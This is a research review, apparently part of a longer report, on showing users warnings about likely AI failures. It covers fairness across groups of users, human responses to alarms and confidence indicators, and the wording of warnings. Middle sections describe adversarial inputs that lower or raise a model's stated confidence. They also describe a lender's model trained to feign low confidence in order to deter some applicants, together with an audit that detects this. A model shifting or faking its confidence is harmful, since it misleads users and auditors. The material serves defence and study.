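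Giving every language the same quota removed these differences and barely changed overall accuracy. However, in the test with the 30-point difference, the quotas lowered accuracy in the worst-served language from 58.1% to 56.3%. A deployer has to decide whether to give all languages equal access to the larger model or give more access to the languages that need it most.

Error rates can also differ between users of the same language. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models did worse for users with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. A failure predictor that uses only the question would give two users who ask the same question the same score, even if the model is less likely to answer one of them correctly.

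For each group it can identify, a deployer can measure the share of queries answered, the error rate among those answers, and the share of declined queries that the model would have answered correctly. Measuring the last requires generating and grading answers to a sample of declined queries, without showing those answers to users.

Error rates for small groups are hard to measure. If 10 of 100 graded answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check the fairness of abstention only for broad groups, which leaves gaps between smaller subgroups unaddressed. An assistant might serve Welsh speakers well on average but fail those who write in a regional dialect.

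### Altered inputs

An outsider may change part of what a model reads, for example by planting text in a document that a user uploads. This could lower the model's confidence and make it decline to answer needlessly, or raise its confidence and remove a warning from an answer that is probably wrong. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes similar risks for systems that choose a model for each query, where altered queries can send easy questions to an expensive model or hard ones to a weak model.

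Innocent rewording doesn't seem to change stated confidence much. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had a robustness score of 0.99 when researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.91 when they reworded the request for confidence.

Deliberate changes have a larger effect. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered inputs to lower the confidence that models state with their answers. The most effective changes cut average confidence by up to 30%. For GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, the largest models tested, the average fall was only 4 to 7 points.

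Those averages include many queries on which the changes had no effect. The changes affected between 27% and 47% of queries and lowered confidence on those by 11 to 14 points. If a deployer sets the model to decline queries when its confidence is below 70%, a 12-point fall would make it decline a query on which it would otherwise have stated 80% confidence.

Changes to the deployer's instructions lowered confidence more than changes to the user's question did. They are also more serious because they can affect every user, so deployers should restrict who can edit those instructions. The common defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were mostly ineffective or made matters worse.

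Persistent arguing can also lower a model's confidence. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers tried to talk models out of their answers over several turns. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence averaged 4.2 out of 5 at the start and fell each round. Asking for a confidence score made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, so a feature meant to warn users may make a system easier to manipulate.

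These tests cover older models and confidence stated with an answer, so they are only indirect evidence about advance warnings. Obadinma and Zhu also only tried to lower confidence. False confidence is more dangerous for users, and it is still unclear how easily an outsider could cause it.

A deployer can test for attempts to lower or raise the system's confidence by having security staff alter a set of graded queries and counting how many cross the warning threshold in each direction. In live use, a sudden rise in declined queries may reveal attempts to lower confidence. Attempts to raise it are harder to notice because the system answers without a warning. To find them, the deployer would have to keep grading a sample of the answers given without warnings.

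It might also help to compare the model's stated confidence with the prediction of an assessor that reads only the user's question. Text planted in an uploaded document can't mislead that assessor, so a large disagreement between the two could prompt a check. But this wouldn't help if an outsider can alter the question itself, and the assessor would also miss real difficulties in the document.

### Feigned uncertainty

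The company running a model may manipulate the confidence it reports. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators' attention, so the lender makes its model report low confidence for them and sends them through a slow review that many will abandon.

The researchers trained a loan-repayment model to report low confidence in its predictions for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted money for home improvements. The training did not make the model less accurate. Its predictions for this group were still right about 94% of the time, so an audit that checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

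An auditor can detect the manipulation because the model is right much more often than its confidence suggests. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 cases, and the model gives 50 of them a confidence of 60%. For 30 of these, the 60% reflects real uncertainty, and the model gets 18 right. The other 20 belong to the targeted group, and it gets 19 right. In total it gets 37 of the 50 right, or 74%, which is 14 points higher than its confidence. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, this gap adds less than one point to the calibration error, so the auditor has to check each confidence level separately.

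A company could cheat by inventing better scores for the auditor, but it may also have good reasons not to hand over its model. The proposed audit deals with both problems using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses test cases with known answers and sets the largest acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy.
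2. The company commits to one model, which means that it can't swap the model later, although the auditor can't see inside it.
3. The company runs the model on every case and proves that the predictions and confidence scores came from that model.
4. The protocol groups the cases by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is within the limit.

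To detect the manipulation, the test cases must include enough of the people the company might target. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of these people from the test cases, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't suspect that a particular group is being targeted may not collect enough cases from it. Small reductions in confidence are also harder to detect, though they are less useful to a company that wants to refuse service.

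The audit also assumes that the model was well calibrated to begin with. Models can be underconfident by accident, as LLaMA3 often was outside English, so failing the audit is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove intent.

The calculations took less than a second per case for small models that use tables of personal data. For an image model that estimates age, each case took about 333 seconds, so 1,000 cases would take almost four days. Rabanser and colleagues did not test language models, which are usually far larger. Also, if a chat assistant said it wasn't sure but gave no score, the auditor would have nothing to compare with its accuracy.

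A company that passes the audit could still treat people unfairly. The audit checks confidence scores, so it would not detect a company that keeps honest scores but applies a stricter threshold to certain people. To catch that, an auditor would also need records of which cases the company declined and the threshold it used. A model that is less accurate for one group without any manipulation can also pass, because its low confidence matches its low accuracy.

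## When users heed, ignore or over-trust warnings

A warning only helps if users act on it, and the earlier cost example assumed a figure for how many would. Most of the evidence on how people respond comes from other kinds of alarm and from experiments in which an AI system gives people advice.

### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

People can trust an alarm by acting when it sounds and by relaxing while it is silent. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls these responses compliance and reliance. A chatbot user who checks a flagged answer is complying, and one who skips checking because there is no flag is relying on the warning system. Over-reliance on the model is different. It means accepting the model's wrong answers, and trusting the absence of a flag too much can lead to it.

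In principle, false alarms should make people trust warnings less, while missed failures should make them less confident when no warning appears. If a smoke alarm often goes off because of burnt toast but never misses a fire, people have reason to doubt its alerts but can still assume there is no fire when it is quiet. If it never goes off without a fire but misses half of all fires, people should leave when it sounds and treat its silence as only weak evidence that they are safe.

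*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. The researchers had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

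As expected, misses didn't slow students' responses to the alarm but did keep them from relaxing when it was silent. Students in the fourth group responded to the alarm in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). During silence, they kept watching the gauge and caught about 95% of the failures that the alarm missed, which made them worse at the joystick task. Their average tracking error was 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none.

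False alarms did more damage than misses, which weakened only students' trust in the alarm's silence. False alarms also weakened trust in its alerts. Students in the third group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm. They seem to have checked the gauge before believing the alarm, yet they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But their tracking error before any alert was 243, clearly worse than with a perfect alarm, though not significantly worse than in the group with misses.

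Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to see the whole system as unreliable. Each group had about eight students, so the size of these effects is uncertain. But 56% of the third group's alerts were correct, compared with 28% in the earlier example of a fairly good failure predictor.

People don't necessarily learn to ignore poor warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer had students look for visual signals with the help of a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Poor warnings on a chatbot could therefore make some users reject correct answers for a long time.

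### Drug alerts in clinics and hospitals

Prescribing software warns clinicians when, for example, two drugs may interact dangerously. Clinicians can usually override the alert and prescribe the drugs anyway. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts. Override rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

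Many of these overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which experts judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Clinicians often said they overrode an alert because the patient had tolerated the drug before or because they would monitor the patient.

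In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts and overrode the rest, using a system that screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, clinicians would have rightly dismissed 41% of the alerts and wrongly dismissed 19%. These estimates are rough because the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

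A clinician who checks the patient's record and then dismisses an alert has responded sensibly, but the dismissal still counts as an override. An override rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean that only one user in five would check a chatbot's answer after a warning. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* likewise cautions against treating overrides as a measure of fatigue or unsafe care.

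Crude rules can produce large numbers of unhelpful alerts. At one teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Combinations of two types of blood thinner caused half of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of those cases. Some false alarms occurred because the system ignored patient details, such as heart measurements. A failure predictor that flags every question about a small railway station has a similar weakness.

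### What causes alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for high override rates, but the term covers at least two problems. Clinicians may receive too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, or they may get used to a particular alert so that it loses its effect. The first problem calls for fewer alerts, while a new design might help with the second.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, if a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, one with five would accept about 10%. Acceptance was also 10%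 lower for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

Six new reminders did not lose their effect over time, which suggests that the number of alerts and their repetition matter more than familiarity. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own results are correlations, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

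### Browser security warnings

Browser warnings show that people don't ignore every kind of frequent warning. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* used data on over 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's secure connection, they clicked through a third in Firefox and, according to WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013), 70.2% in Chrome. The researchers thought that Chrome's users were either ignoring valid warnings or seeing too many invalid ones. These figures are more than a decade old, and browser warnings have changed since.

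Chatbot use differs from both settings. Clinicians are experts who can often tell that an alert doesn't apply, whereas someone who asks when a station closed usually can't judge a warning without looking elsewhere. But a regular chatbot user might see warnings about as often as clinicians see prescribing alerts, and about as many are likely to be false alarms.

Browser warnings reach an audience more like chatbot users, but they block the page until the user makes a choice, and the safe choice is to leave. With a chatbot, the safe choice takes more effort, such as finding another source. A user can also ignore a chatbot's warning without clicking anything, so the deployer has no override rate to measure. People may therefore ignore chatbot warnings more often than they ignored the browsers' malware warnings, though this is inferred rather than measured.

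### Telling people that a model has deferred

A warning can also affect how well people do a task themselves. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) asked 198 people to decide whether photos from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photos because its predictions were likely to be unreliable. Each person judged 20 photos with a message that the system had deferred, 20 with its prediction, 20 with both and 20 with neither.

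| Accuracy of participants | Deferral not shown | Deferral shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction not shown | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

The bottom row is derived from the averages the paper reports. People did best when they were told the system had deferred but weren't shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people concentrate harder, though they didn't test this.

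Seeing only the system's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photos that the system had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. The harm was larger than the benefit because people and the system tended to find the same photos difficult. People's unaided answers already agreed with the system 70% of the time when it was right, so its prediction could correct relatively few of them, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong, so it could mislead more.

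The researchers chose the photos so that the system was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction alone would help only when the system was right more than 63% of the time, since 8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 0.63. Across all the photos on which it deferred, the system was right about 58% of the time.

The best condition in this experiment resembles an advance warning, because people learned that the system was likely to fail before its answer could influence them. But they could also find the answer by looking more closely at the photo. Someone who doesn't know when a station closed can't work it out by thinking harder, so a warning would help only if it led them to another source. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern to hold for every task or level of expertise.

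### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A warning that makes people more careful with wrong answers may also make them reject right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 people. Each participant answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half was good and half was bad.

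The first group saw the plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify it. The third saw highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out.

The table shows the results for the law school questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last two columns show how often, based on these results, people would choose correctly between their own answer and the advice if half or a tenth of that advice were bad.

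| | Followed bad advice | Rejected good advice | Right choices, half of advice bad | Right choices, a tenth bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 55% | 64% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 57% | 53% |
| Unstated answer | 37% | 42% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and unstated answers both significantly reduced over-reliance. Both also seemed to increase under-reliance, but not by a statistically significant amount. If the figures for highlighting are accurate, it helps people make more right choices only when more than about 44% of the advice is bad, and with a better model they would do better without it. This is a reason to warn users only about queries with a high risk of failure, where extra caution is more likely to be justified.

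Only the disclaimer seemed to reduce both errors, and the evidence for this is weak. To measure the balance between the two errors, the researchers divided how often people followed good advice by how often they followed bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), a difference that would be fairly unlikely if the disclaimer had no effect. But the researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result like this could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions.

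The disclaimer was also the same on good and bad advice, so people could not use it to decide which advice to doubt. At best, it made them read more carefully. Participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that its effect may fade as people get used to it.

The jar questions showed the trade-off more clearly. The fourth group had to do the last step of the calculation to find out what number the model suggested. If any move towards that number counts as following the advice, this group followed bad advice 57% of the time, compared with 85% for people given plain advice. But they also failed to use good advice 33% of the time, compared with 9%. Both differences were statistically significant. Some people probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

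None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy. Across all groups, accuracy on the law school questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after people saw the advice. It would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. On these questions, people's confidence rose more when they chose wrongly whether to follow the advice than when they chose correctly.

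Whether over-reliance or under-reliance matters more depends on the use. A deployer might accept more under-reliance in a medical assistant, where a wrong answer could injure someone, than in an assistant for pub quizzes. The deployer therefore has to measure both. If a test reports only a fall in over-reliance, a warning could look successful when it has simply made people distrust the model.

### Trusting an answer that has no warning

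Warnings may also change how people treat answers that have no warning. In the earlier example with 100 failures in 1,000 queries, the predictor catches 70 failures and leaves 750 answers unflagged, 30 of them wrong. That is an error rate of 4%, compared with 10% for all answers, so it is reasonable for users to be a little less careful with unflagged answers.

Users may relax too much, though. Suppose that, before the deployer introduced warnings, they checked a random 30% of answers and caught half of the errors in them, or 15. If they now check every flagged answer and no others, they catch 35. If they check only one flagged answer in five and no others, they catch seven, so the warnings have left them worse off.

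The alarm experiment by Dixon and colleagues suggests that people can stay alert when they know that an alarm misses failures. But the researchers had told the students about the misses, and the screen showed after every trial whether the student had been right. Chatbot users may get neither kind of help. Someone who reads a wrong closing date with no warning may never discover the error, or learn that the warnings miss some failures. It is reasonable to expect such users to trust the absence of a warning more than the students did, but the experiment didn't test this.

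The absence of a warning may have affected participants in the wildlife experiment too. They knew that the system deferred on some photos, but not that it had deferred on all of them, so when they saw no deferral message they may have assumed that the photo was easy. Some of the 3.5-point advantage of showing the message could therefore come from people taking less care when it was missing, rather than from the message making them more careful. Separating the two effects would require another group that had never heard of deferral.

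Highlighting raises the same question within a single answer, because unmarked words may look safe. On the law school questions, highlighting was the only condition in which confidence rose significantly more after wrong choices than after right ones. The highlighting may have confused participants, or they may have taken unmarked text as approved, which Bo and colleagues didn't ask about. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one person took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already verified the answer, but this doesn't show how people interpret text without a label.

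None of these experiments directly measured whether people trust an unflagged chatbot answer more because other answers have warnings. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to two groups and show both the same answers, but with warnings on the riskiest ones for only one group. They would then compare how often each group accepted wrong answers that the predictor had failed to flag. If the group with warnings accepted more of them, the warnings would have increased people's trust in wrong answers that had none.

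## Wording, form and timing of a warning

A deployer that decides to warn users about the station question also has to choose the warning's form and where it appears. The warning could be a "low confidence" label, the figure 60%, or a sentence that begins "I'm not sure". It could appear before the answer or next to it. Warren and colleagues compared several of these forms in interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 US adults and an experiment with 5,151 participants.

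### What people think "confidence" means

The interviewees were 16 to 29 years old and used AI tools at least once a week. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

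Suppose the local history assistant lists the closing dates of ten stations and marks the list "80% confident". A user who takes this as the chance that the whole list is right may use it as it stands. A user who thinks it means 80% of the dates are right will expect two wrong ones and look for them. A user who thinks, as one interviewee did, that the assistant has verified the list may not check anything.

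Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the chatbot calculated them. Several said they would use the signal to decide how much checking to do, or, as one put it, "how much research I should put in myself".

In the survey, 79% of people said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information elsewhere online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. People reported these habits themselves, and they may check less often than they say.

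### Labels, percentages and sources

In the experiment, each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. The screenshots came in six versions:

- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
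- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

The indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated accuracy at 3.77 on average when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, although the percentages on the screenshots were as far apart as 85% and 30%. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount.

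Initial trust was lower with percentages than with labels or source icons. This doesn't make percentages a worse choice, because the averages combine screenshots that showed 85% with others that showed 30%, and a good indicator should make people trust the 30% screenshots less. It matters more whether people distinguish 85% from 30% better than they distinguish "high" from "low". Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats in how well people made this distinction, as measured by perceived accuracy.

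Making the indicator more prominent didn't help either. People had a slightly worse first impression of the chatbot with the bubble than with the small label. They felt best equipped to judge an answer when it came with sources and a sentence about confidence. They rated that version 3.50 for sufficient information, compared with 3.34 for the bubble.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the format made no significant difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points after right answers and fell by 1.42 after wrong ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, it fell by 0.57 points for people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially damaging and that developers may do better to err on the side of caution. However, people who saw high confidence also tended to start with more trust, so they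 had more of it to lose. Cautious indicators would also cause more false alarms.

Each person in the experiment saw only one static screenshot and gave ratings, without having to make a decision or act on the answer. The indicator always appeared with the answer, so the results don't apply directly to warnings shown before it. The researchers also assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator was no guide to whether an answer was right. The results therefore show how people react to an indicator at first sight, but not whether an accurate one would help them catch errors.

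### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) did measure decisions. The researchers asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw plain answers. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

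| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording significantly improved accuracy over plain answers. Even with that wording, people did no better than those who saw no AI answers. But the AI was wrong half the time, which made the test unusually hard. Plain answers raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% on questions the AI got right and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% on those it got wrong. At those rates, plain answers would help people overall if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time.

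An exploratory analysis compared answers with and without an expression of doubt within the same group. When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. When it was right, first-person doubt lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If a mistake is equally bad in either case, adding the doubt is worthwhile when the AI's chance of being wrong is above 3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26%. Impersonal wording raised accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when it was right, so its threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough because the analysis covered only eight questions, but they suggest that a deployer shouldn't add doubt to answers that are very likely to be right.

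The same analysis offers some evidence on whether warnings make people trust unflagged answers too much. When a wrong answer expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw only plain answers. Seeing first-person doubt about some answers therefore seems to have made people more careful with the others. The figure for the impersonal group was 32.8%, which is no sign of a change in either direction. But Kim and colleagues placed the doubt at random, so answers without it were no more likely to be correct. People might be less careful with unflagged answers if they learned that a real predictor was usually right.

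This extra care may come with less willingness to use the system. Willingness to use it in future was 2.91 out of 5 in the first-person group, compared with 3.25 among people who saw plain answers.

People in the first-person group were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group). The impersonal group more often thought that the question was inherently hard or that the system had found conflicting information. The first-person wording is more accurate for failure prediction. Local archives may clearly record a station's closing date even though the model often gets it wrong, so "It's not clear when the station closed" would be misleading.

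Small changes in wording may matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

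People relied on "I'm fairly sure it's" as often as on "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular doubt. If a deployer intends "fairly sure" as a mild warning, users may not notice it. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, because each phrase seems to have had only about 25 responses (every figure is a multiple of 4%).

A deployer also can't use these figures to predict how much people will rely on an answer that uses a given phrase. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" led almost everyone to reject the answer, yet participants in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with 73.4% of the answers that began with first-person doubt. Those answers went on to give an explanation and links, and participants could check them before deciding.

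### Matching the words to the risk

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a model's uncertainty its answers convey to users. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities that the models gave to possible answers.

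The models' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of this information did not reach them. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the team had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. They also gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning may therefore lose some of its effect if a long, fluent answer follows it.

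The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, using only the cases where a participant had happened to see the matching phrase. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because this was a simulation, no participant had a session in which the wording was consistently reliable. People who could learn that "I am not sure" was a useful signal might respond to it more strongly.

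Matched wording improved participants' estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that the model was likely to be wrong but didn't know the right answer. Across the experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, people could search the internet, and they did so 34.1% of the time after first-person doubt, compared with 23.0% without it. The two studies differ in many other ways, but this suggests that a warning is most useful to people who can check the answer. Someone who reads that a closing date may be wrong gains little if they can only guess another year.

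Matching the wording to a model's raw confidence could also mislead users. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Without recalibration, users would get too little warning about hard questions and some unnecessary warnings about easy ones.

### Describing weak spots

Deployers can also tell people before they start which kinds of query the model handles badly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested lessons that do this on two tasks in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos with help from an AI detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

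The researchers first collected cases in which people had worked with and without the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases where people should have followed the AI more, or less, than they did. A language model described each group in words. To sharpen a description, the algorithm looked for cases outside the group that fit the description and cases inside the group that didn't. For example, the language model first described one group as highways at night. After the algorithm found a night photo of a street full of cars, the language model added that the roads were empty.

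Each lesson began with an example from one group. The participant answered it, saw whether they and the AI were right, and then read a description of the group and learned how accurate people and the AI usually were on it. Some participants got no lessons but saw advice on whether to use the AI's answer, placed beside each relevant answer. Others got both lessons and advice.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
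|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| After lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With advice beside the AI's answers | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| After lessons, with advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights but had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that there was less to gain on the exam questions because GPT-3.5 was so much better at them than people, and that its explanations often already included expressions of uncertainty. Showing advice beside the exam answers added six seconds per question and seemed to lower accuracy by about five points, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests).

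The gain on traffic lights came from something the lessons added, perhaps the practice with feedback, so it doesn't show that a written notice would work. Every participant, including those without lessons, had read a card about the AI's strengths and weaknesses. For instance, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photos with more than five traffic lights but 62% on those with one to four.

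Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, put descriptions of an AI's weak spots next to its output. They asked 225 people to detect fake hotel reviews or to classify satellite images or birds, using simulated AI predictions. Each person saw 30 items. The AI was 95% accurate on 20 ordinary items, and the other 10 came from two groups on which it was 40% or 20% accurate. Some participants saw a description on those 10 items, such as a note that the AI was 20% accurate for this type.

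On reviews and birds, people who saw the descriptions did better than people without any AI, by about 14 and 8 percentage points respectively. But they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the AI's predictions. On satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate without help, and the descriptions made no significant difference.

The results for fake reviews show why a warning should say what to do next. On reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time. Each review was either real or fake, so always choosing the opposite of the AI's prediction would have been right 80% of the time. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. By contrast, people telling apart two similar kinds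 of woodpecker could look again at the photo, and those with descriptions corrected many errors that people with only the AI's predictions missed.

People who saw descriptions also seemed to rely more on the AI for items without one, which was sensible here because the AI was nearly always right about them. The medical experiment suggested the opposite effect, as first-person doubt seemed to make people more careful with the other answers too. Perhaps a specific description makes people doubt the AI on only one type of item, while "I'm not sure" makes them doubt the whole system. If so, a deployer that uses specific warnings needs a predictor that rarely misses failures.

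### Before the answer or beside it

None of these experiments warned people about a particular query before the model answered it. The lessons came before people used the AI, and the other signals came with its output. The closest evidence is the wildlife-photo experiment described earlier, in which people did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. The researchers varied whether people saw the prediction, but not whether the message came before or after it.

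The case for an early warning therefore rests mainly on judgement. An early warning gives users options that a later one can't. They can add a document, ask a narrower question, choose a stronger model or not run the query at all. For a short factual question, these options may not be worth the interruption, because the user could read the answer and its warning together a second later. They matter more when an agent is about to spend an hour on a task.

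Suppose a coding agent fails 40 of 100 tasks and each attempt costs $5. A predictor that flags 70% of failures and 20% of successes would flag 28 tasks that will fail and 12 that will succeed. If users cancel all 40, they save $200 but lose 12 working programs, or about $17 saved per program lost. Most working programs are probably worth more than that, so users would do better to respond to the warning by adding missing details or splitting up the task. A warning shown beside the finished code would come too late for those changes, but it could still help users choose which programs to test carefully.

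A user who sees a warning before an hour-long task may have forgotten it by the time the agent delivers a tidy report. For long tasks, the deployer could show the warning at the start and repeat it with the result, updated with anything the agent has learned. But repetition may make users less likely to heed warnings. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats.

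A direct test would give three groups the same questions and answers. One group would see each warning before the answer, another would see the same warning beside the answer, and a third would see no warnings. Participants should be able to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or continue, because those choices are the main reason to warn early. Researchers would measure final accuracy, time spent, and how often people accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

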